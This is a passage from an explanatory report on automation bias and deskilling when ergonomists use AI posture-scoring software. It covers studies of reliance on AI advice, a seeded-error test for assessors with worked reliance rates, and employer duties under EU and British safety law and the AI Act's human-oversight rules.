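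Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case with an AI chatbot. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They apparently knew that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether it had improved them. An ergonomist who has changed a risk score from 5 to 9 after using AI may also be unable to tell whether the new score is better, so asking "Did the software mislead you?" is a poor test.

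Teaching assessors how a particular tool fails should help more than a general warning. In the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, people missed most of the errors that they could spot only by understanding a rule. An ergonomist who doesn't know that the software counts an empty load field as zero can't catch that mistake by looking harder. The employer can teach the weaknesses found in tests of the product, such as trouble with hidden wrists or underestimated reach. But assessors who know about a weakness can still miss it in a particular case.

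A warning may work better if it appears with the case it concerns. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

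The result is encouraging, but the physicians saw the cues throughout, so it doesn't show whether they would check more carefully without the cues. The trial also can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. An ergonomic version would need a second opinion on each score, perhaps from another vendor's software. But two products that both estimate the position of a hidden wrist could give the same wrong score and turn the light green.

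### Practice with actual failures

Some of the best evidence on practice comes from simulated process control, in which people supervise an automated system and step in when it fails. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run the life support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check everything it reported by opening the readings themselves, but they had two other tasks at the same time.

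The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each practice session how well they had detected the faults. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and then gave a false diagnosis.

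| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Practice made a large difference to how students handled the first miss, even in a study with usable data from only 23 participants. By the second miss, the students who had received only a warning had nearly caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. An ergonomist is less likely to learn this way at work, where a falsely low score may never be discovered.

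The practice did not carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and those who had practised with missed faults did no better than the others. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't check the system more often when the aid reported no problem.

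This suggests that ergonomists' practice has to include each important type of error. Someone who has learned to distrust the software when it misplaces a knee may still accept a green rating for a wrist or an empty load field. A practice set could include a posture scored too low, another scored too high, a missed hazard and a badly chosen video frame. It also needs plenty of correct scores, or the ergonomist may learn to reject whatever the software reports.

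About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. The trainer should therefore ask ergonomists to explain what is wrong with a score, because a record of them replaying the clip doesn't show that they understood it.

The students trained and took the test on the same day, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. The trials by Qazi and Hayden don't settle this either. An employer could test this by retesting ergonomists after three months and including one type of error they never practised.

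### Feedback on one's own reliance

A trainer could also tell each ergonomist how often they had accepted wrong scores and rejected right ones. The closest evidence comes from *Engaging with AI* (2025), in which a display comparing people's performance with the AI's did not significantly improve how they relied on it, although they seemed to appreciate the information. However, people who answered reflective questions from the AI about its own suggestions became more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow incorrect ones.

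*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) helps explain why feedback fails. People may not change their opinion of the AI, may change it too little, or may change it but continue to rely on the AI as before. After a training session, for example, an ergonomist might sincerely tell the manager that the software is unreliable for wrists, then accept the next wrist score without a second view.

A trainer could give specific feedback, such as "You accepted three of the four scores that had no load," so that the ergonomist knows what to check next time. A general comment like "You rely on the software too much" could make them reject good trunk scores. Whether specific feedback works better is untested, and the trainer would have to judge it by the ergonomist's later ratings instead of their stated trust.

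### Losing the skill to score unaided

Ergonomists need some scoring skill to recognise a wrong score, and regular use of the software may reduce the practice that maintains that skill. The best-known evidence of this kind of skill loss is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). In late 2021, four centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and doctors then used it for some examinations but not others.

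The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

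The study was observational, so something other than the software could have caused the decline. The second group of patients included more men and more people under sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences and still found a decline, but Zhou expects some confounding remains. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how many growths they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that difference was not statistically significant.

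Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised two more objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, including those done with it, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and Osmani suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

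A newer study did not find a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

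| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by then, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and end after doctors stop using the AI. A temporary loss would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

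However, the Norwegian study doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio went as low as 0.76, which corresponds roughly to a fall from 28% to 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and all of them were gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

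van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, argue that people don't necessarily do worse work when they practise a task less. They may pay more attention to something else that matters. Their letter calls this skill reallocation and considers it unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply published alongside the letter, the Polish researchers described their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

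It is unclear whether either pattern applies to ergonomists, because comparisons such as the veterinary study did not follow them before and after they began using the software at work. Some reallocation could be welcome, as long as ergonomists can still tell when a joint angle is badly wrong.

Regular unaided assessments would help an employer notice a decline. van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simple measure of the change:

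drift = (later unaided performance − earlier unaided performance) / time between the tests

The method has been tried only in a computer simulation. Suppose an ergonomist chooses the right action level for 30 of 40 clips in January and 26 of 40 similar clips in July. Performance has dropped from 75% to 65%, a drift of about −1.7 points a month. With so few clips, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 30 points to a rise of about 10. The employer would need more clips, or results from several ergonomists, before concluding that anyone had lost skill.

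### A test with seeded errors

To test whether assessors catch wrong scores, an employer has to record what each assessor thought before seeing the AI score and what they decided afterwards. The employer can run this test in five steps.

1. Collect clips of jobs that ergonomists have already assessed, with the measured weights and reaches.
2. Ask a panel to agree on reference ratings without seeing the software's scores.
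3. Have each assessor rate every clip unaided, and save the ratings.
4. A few weeks later, show the clips again in a new order with AI scores. Most of the scores should be right and some should be seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong. A few clips should have no score.
5. Save the final ratings and compare them with the first ones and the reference.

The clips without a score show how often assessors change their ratings when no software influences them. If they abandon one in eight correct ratings on these clips, they would probably have abandoned about the same share on the scored clips even without seeing a score, and the employer shouldn't attribute those changes to the software.

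Seeded errors should resemble the product's real mistakes and be large enough to change the action level. Assessors must also be able to catch them, or accepting them wouldn't count as over-reliance.

The results give two rates, which Raees and Papangelis describe in their review. Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the assessor was right at first and the software was wrong:

relative self-reliance = cases in which the assessor stayed right / all such cases

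Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the assessor was wrong at first and the software was right:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the assessor corrected the rating / all such cases

Here, a rating is right if it falls in the same action level as the reference. In an invented example, an assessor rates 36 clips and then sees an AI score for each, 12 of which contain a seeded error. The assessor's first rating is right for 8 of those 12 clips and the final rating is still right for 5 of the 8, so relative self-reliance is 5/8, or 63%. For the 24 clips with a correct AI score, the first rating is wrong for 10, and the assessor corrects 7 of them, so relative AI reliance is 7/10, or 70%.

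With so few cases, these figures are very imprecise. If the assessor had abandoned one more correct rating, the first rate would have been 50%, and if they had abandoned one fewer, it would have been 75%. The 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 86% for 5 out of 8, and about 40% to 89% for 7 out of 10. Even 50 out of 80 would leave an interval of about 52% to 72%. Ten assessors could supply those 80 cases, but the uncertainty would then be somewhat larger than this interval suggests, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A small test can therefore reveal a serious problem across a team, but it is a poor basis for ranking individuals.

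Both rates are necessary because people can do well on one and badly on the other. In the dermatology part of *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), professionals averaged 85% on relative self-reliance but only 10% on relative AI reliance. A test containing only seeded errors would have hidden the low AI reliance. The study also had non-experts judge art, and those who did better with misleading advice tended to do worse with correct advice.

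### Why the override rate proves little

A low rate of overriding the software doesn't show whether an ergonomist catches wrong scores, because it could mean that the software is good, that the ergonomist is careless, or both. If the software is right about 95 jobs in 100, a perfect assessor overrides it 5 times and one who approves every report without reading it never does. Over a week of 40 reports, the expected difference is 2 overrides. A manager may still prefer to count overrides because the records already contain that number.

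A higher rate isn't necessarily better. In the table, Assessor A is the one from the example above, and Assessor B gave the same first ratings. Whenever either assessor gives a wrong final rating to a clip with a seeded error, they have accepted the software's action level.

| First rating | AI score | Clips | A right at the end | B right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 5 | 1 |
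| Wrong | Right | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 36 | 26 | 18 |

Each of them overrides the software 8 times (22%). A overrides five wrong scores and three right ones, while B overrides one wrong score and seven right ones. Each had 22 correct ratings when working alone, so the software raised A's total by four and lowered B's by four.

Real overrides can be just as misdirected. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, for a total override rate of 30.5%. Changing how the interface presented the advice altered how often people followed it, but didn't make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect. A manager who looked only at the override rate could have mistaken that change for an improvement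 or a decline in judgement.

### Keeping the reference ratings independent

Every rate in the test depends on which scores the panel decided were right. Suppose a panel would score a job 8, high risk, but first sees the software's score of 6, medium risk, and settles on 7, also medium. An assessor who correctly scores the job 8 then appears to have rejected good advice, and one who copied the 6 appears to have been right, so the test misses the error it is supposed to find.

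*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, November 2026) shows how much the choice of reference labels can matter. In the study, 51 high-school students looked for signs of osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI that was often wrong. The researchers compared the students' answers first with labels from a public database, then with new labels from a radiologist and two trainee radiologists, who worked without seeing the AI's output, the old labels or the students' answers. The panel found 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to classify.

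| Reference labels | Images | Over-reliance, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Database | All 50 | 15.6% |
| Database | The 27 clear ones | 11.4% |
| Panel | The 27 clear ones | 7.8% |

The students' decisions were the same in every row. More than half of the fall came from leaving out the ambiguous images, and the rest came from changing the labels. Under the new labels, 101 decisions to agree with the AI on three images changed from over-reliance to justified reliance, while 51 on two other images changed the other way.

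The study's panel never saw the AI's answers, so the study didn't test how seeing them would affect a panel. It also can't show that the panel was right and the database wrong. The three panel members often disagreed before they discussed the images, and Baltay and colleagues treat the panel's labels as a competing reference, not a proven correction. But if choosing one set of expert labels over another can halve or double the measured over-reliance, it would be reckless to let the software influence either set.

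An ergonomic panel will probably find some clips ambiguous too. It should decide which ones to leave out before anyone sees how the assessors rated them, and report how many it removed. Measurements can settle some disagreements about weight and reach, but not all disagreements about posture.

### Keeping seeded errors out of live work

Testers must never put a deliberately wrong score in the record of a job that someone is about to assess or change. If a tester lowers a real packing line's score and the ergonomist doesn't notice, the company may close the file and leave the lifting unchanged. Even if the tester plans to correct the score afterwards, it could by then have reached a manager's report or a scheduling system that assigns work automatically.

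A test of whether assessors catch wrong scores should run in a separate copy of the software that can't send scores anywhere else. Video clips from another site are safest, because an ergonomist who remembers a false score won't later apply it to a job they are responsible for. The assessors should know that they are taking a test and that some scores are wrong, but not which ones. At the end, the tester should show them every planted error and explain it, which also gives them practice with wrong scores.

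People who know that a test contains errors will probably check more carefully than usual, so their results will probably overstate how well they catch wrong scores in everyday work. To measure everyday performance, the employer can randomly sample finished assessments, including ones in which the ergonomist accepted the software's score, and have a second ergonomist rate the same jobs without seeing the software's score or the first ergonomist's rating. If the two ergonomists choose different action levels, someone can return to the workstation and take measurements.

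## Who answers for the assessment in law and professional guidance

If an ergonomist misses a wrong score and a worker gets hurt, the employer usually has to answer for it. Safety law in the EU and Great Britain makes the employer responsible for assessing risk, and buying software doesn't transfer that duty to the vendor. The EU's AI Act will add duties for some AI systems from December 2027, but it is unsettled which ergonomic scoring tools the Act will cover.

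### The employer's duty to assess risk

The EU's framework directive on safety at work, adopted in 1989 and applied through national laws, requires employers to have an assessment of the risks to their workers. They must assign workers to help with prevention, or bring in a competent outside service if nobody in the company is suitable. Hiring an outside service doesn't release the employer from responsibility. The directive has no special rule for software, but if hiring a human expert doesn't release the employer, a software subscription presumably doesn't either.

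In Great Britain, the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require employers to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment and to appoint competent people to help. Competent people are those with enough training and experience or knowledge.

Neither law stops an employer from using an AI score as evidence, but whether the assessment is good enough depends on what else it covers. For lifting and carrying, Britain's Manual Handling Operations Regulations 1992 require employers to consider factors including the task, the load, the working environment and the individual's capability. A posture score with the load field left empty covers only some of these. An employer who filed the software's report as the whole assessment would probably struggle to show that it was suitable and sufficient.

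British employers must also review an assessment if they have reason to suspect it is no longer valid. A worker's complaint of back pain in a job with a low score seems to be such a reason.

The United States has no federal ergonomics standard, because Congress repealed one in 2001. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies mainly on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. That duty doesn't expressly require a written ergonomic assessment. Some states go further. California requires employers to evaluate jobs after certain repetitive motion injuries, and Minnesota requires ergonomics programmes in some workplaces, including large warehouses.

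In an American case, OSHA could still use a stored AI score to argue that a company recognised a hazard, for example if the company's software had scored a job 11 and nobody had acted.

### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves many of its strictest duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, usually the vendors, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

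Article 14 also refers to automation bias by name. Overseers must be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations, such as an ergonomic risk score, for a human decision.

The trial of AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy on its own. A vendor who only added a warning to the manual would leave most of the problem unsolved. The requirement that people can interpret the output correctly is more useful for ergonomics, because it gives an employer grounds to ask for a report that marks the fields nobody filled in.

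Article 26 covers organisations that use high-risk systems. An employer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. According to AlgorithmWatch's *AI & labor law*, employers must also tell workers and their representatives when they use high-risk AI that affects the employment relationship.

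These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for employment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028.

The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Providers who follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period under Article 111 for systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. A scoring tool on sale today may therefore be exempt until its vendor changes the design significantly.

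### Whether an ergonomic scoring tool is high-risk

A scoring tool could become high-risk because of how an employer uses it to manage workers, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product.

The employment category of high-risk AI includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treats "monitor" and "evaluate" as alternatives, so systematic monitoring is enough to put a system in this category, even if it doesn't affect anyone's pay or hours. Behaviour includes how well workers follow workplace rules, and the Commission gives "employee risk profiling" as an example.

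However, the European Commission excludes systems that employers use exclusively for medical or safety reasons. A footnote applies this exclusion to systems that measure muscle movement or fatigue, though they may be high-risk if an employer uses the measurements to judge performance. None of the examples on the Commission's *Employment* page is a posture tool, so this footnote is probably the closest guidance available.

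On this reading, a tool that scores the packing line to decide whether the line needs a lift table is outside the category. The same tool probably falls within the category if it ranks the packers by how often they stoop and a supervisor uses the ranking in appraisals.

The vendor's intentions also matter. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) explains that "intended use" means the same as the Act's "intended purpose", which the provider sets out in its instructions, technical documents and sales materials. A vendor who advertises a leaderboard of careful lifters may therefore have made the product high-risk, even if the manual calls it a safety tool. If the vendor sells a tool only for safety and an employer turns it into an appraisal system, Article 25 can treat the employer as the provider, with much heavier duties.

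An ergonomist's approval doesn't change whether an AI tool is classified as high-risk. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can be high-risk when it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes the final one. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* makes the same point about clinicians. Human oversight is itself a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

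The Act exempts some systems that only improve the result of a completed human activity. In one of the Commission's examples, an exam supervisor suspects a student of cheating and then uses AI to confirm or reject the suspicion. An ergonomist who saves a rating before opening the AI score works in the same order, so a judge-first procedure might support an argument for exemption. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, and a tool that evaluates named workers would probably do that.

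The table applies the draft guidelines to six possible uses. The classifications are inferences, and a court could disagree.

| Use of the tool | Likely classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a job, and only the safety team sees the result | Not high-risk | The purpose is purely safety |
| Warns a worker about a posture and tells nobody else | Not high-risk, unless its design puts pressure on workers to produce more | It supports the worker |
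| Ranks named workers for appraisals | High-risk | It evaluates behaviour |
| Shows supervisors each worker's scores for safety coaching | Unsettled | The purpose is safety, but this is close to risk profiling |
| Gives lighter tasks to workers with high strain scores | Unsettled | It may allocate tasks by personal characteristics |
| Stops a machine when a worker is in a dangerous position | Depends on the product rules | It may be a safety component |

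The AI Act generally bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer should be careful with a posture tool that also claims to detect stress. Data protection law applies whether or not a tool is high-risk, because a video of an identifiable worker is personal data.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions for the safety component route. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law must require an outside body to assess that product. A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or limit harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property.

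A falsely low REBA score can contribute to an injury. But a phone app that scores a video isn't part of a machine, so it probably doesn't meet the first condition. The answer could change if a manufacturer built the same pose estimation into a robot that stops when a worker leans towards it.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude critical systems such as AI-supported braking. The European Union does call for a "targeted" definition in the preamble to the Omnibus, and the Commission wrote its draft guidelines before this change.

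Employers therefore can't treat the guidelines as settled. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, and Angene expected a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation. In the meantime, a cautious employer can score jobs instead of people and keep the scores out of personnel files.

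### What occupational bodies advise

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the British regulations, says that existing safety law already covers AI. It expects employers to assess and control the risks of any AI that affects health and safety. For a scoring tool, this would mean assessing the tool as well as the jobs, for example by asking what happens if the tool misses a pinch grip. The HSE is describing how it intends to apply the law, whereas the bodies below only give advice.

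The EU's safety agency, EU-OSHA, commissioned *Cognitive automation*, a report on how AI takes over mental work. Rosen, Donoghue and colleagues (2022), who wrote it, recommend looking at tasks instead of whole jobs, because automation has more often changed parts of jobs than replaced them. They sort tasks by whether they involve information, people or objects, and they distinguish AI that assists a worker from AI that takes over the task.

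An employer could sort an ergonomist's work in the same way. Filling in a worksheet is an information task that software can largely take over, but asking a packer when their back hurts involves dealing with a person, which the software doesn't do.

There was little research behind such advice at the time. Rosen and colleagues screened 33 reviews and meta-analyses on AI, and only four had direct or indirect implications for health and safety.

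*How to make AI healthier and safer for workers*, published by the Institute for Work & Health in September 2026, gives more recent advice. It covers seven points in an AI system's life. The first is the decision about what the system is for, when the institute recommends assessing how the system could affect workers and involving them in its design. At the next point, the institute warns that training data may leave out some groups of people. A buyer of posture software could ask whether the vendor has tested it on people of different heights and body shapes, and on people wearing the protective clothing used on site.

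The institute also recommends sharing responsibility for AI (for example, through a committee), communicating openly about how the organisation uses it, and improving knowledge of AI across the workplace. A committee could stop one ergonomist from carrying the whole burden, but it could also leave nobody clearly responsible for a particular score. The institute calls its framework preliminary and based it on existing literature, not a workplace trial.

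The International Ergonomics Association (IEA) has set up a technical committee on AI and work. The IEA's *AI and Work (AIW)* page lists principles that include explainability, auditability and a way for workers to challenge decisions, but it doesn't yet offer guidance on checking an AI score. The committee plans a white paper on the state of the field and a track at the IEA's 2027 congress in London.

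### Blame without the power to disagree

A person named as responsible for an assessment can be blamed for it without being able to correct it. For instance, an ergonomist who approves 40 reports a week may have neither the time nor the authority to reopen a file. If a worker later develops a shoulder injury, the employer can still point to the ergonomist's signature.

Ståhl and Romani describe a similar problem in a hypothetical case, where a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise the driver's colleague. The system gives no explanation and keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that the people who design, make and deploy the technology should be accountable, not workers.

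The driver has only a moment to react, while an ergonomist can replay the video and measure the reach. It is fair to expect ergonomists to use their expertise, but only if the employer gives them the time and access they need.

Supporters of oversight rules can reply that the law can demand these conditions. Article 26 already requires competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, but the framework directive requires employers to give adequate time to the workers they designate to help with prevention, and forbids putting those workers at a disadvantage because of that work. The British regulations also require employers to give the competent people they appoint enough time and resources. The duties in the directive and the British regulations apply even if the scoring tool is not high-risk.

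The Commission's draft guidelines also consider how human oversight works in practice. In one example, a ride-hailing company formally has human oversight of drivers' pay, but an algorithm sets the pay and appeals rarely change anything. The Commission classifies the system as high-risk despite the formal oversight.

The reply is only partly convincing. Article 26 will not protect an ergonomist before December 2027, and it may never cover the many tools that score jobs purely for safety. "Adequate time" also has no set number of hours, but an employer can estimate one. At the trade estimate of 15 to 30 minutes per manual assessment, scoring 40 jobs independently would take 10 to 20 hours a week, not counting site visits. An ergonomist with four hours for those 40 jobs has six minutes per report. In that case, the employer should either give the ergonomist fewer reports or stop describing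 the signature as an expert assessment.

The ergonomist's authority can also be checked. They should be able to reopen the assessment of a job with a low score, ask for another video and delay a decision until someone has measured the load. They may not control the budget, but the manager who does should have to respond in writing when the ergonomist disagrees.

### What a defensible assessment record contains

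British employers with five or more employees must record the significant findings of their risk assessments. Neither the regulations that require this nor the AI Act sets out a form for recording how an AI score influenced an ergonomic assessment. The entries proposed below would let another ergonomist reconstruct the decision. They use the earlier stockroom crate example, with some invented details.

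| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Job and assessor | Lifting crates to the top shelf; two workers observed; assessor's name and qualifications |
| Software and video | Product and version; side view from 3 metres; the frame the software chose |
| Source of each input | Joint angles from software; 12 kg from a scale; grip from observation; cold not assessed |
| First rating | 7, with reasons, saved before the assessor opened the AI score |
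| AI score | 6, with the load field empty |
| Final rating | 8, after checking the load on the scale and the shelf height against the worker's shoulder |
| Workers' accounts | Sore shoulders late in the shift; faster stacking when deliveries are late |
| Recommendation and reply | Move the crates to a lower shelf; manager's name, decision, reason and date |
| Next review | After the change, or sooner if a worker reports pain, someone moves the camera or the vendor updates the software |

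If the manager refuses to move the crates, a record of the reply protects the ergonomist from blame, because it shows that the ergonomist identified the risk and the manager chose to accept it.

The record should describe the job without naming the workers on video or linking them to their reports of pain. Names would add sensitive health information to the file and make the scores easier to use in an appraisal. The employer should also keep the record for much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs, because a musculoskeletal disorder can take years to develop.
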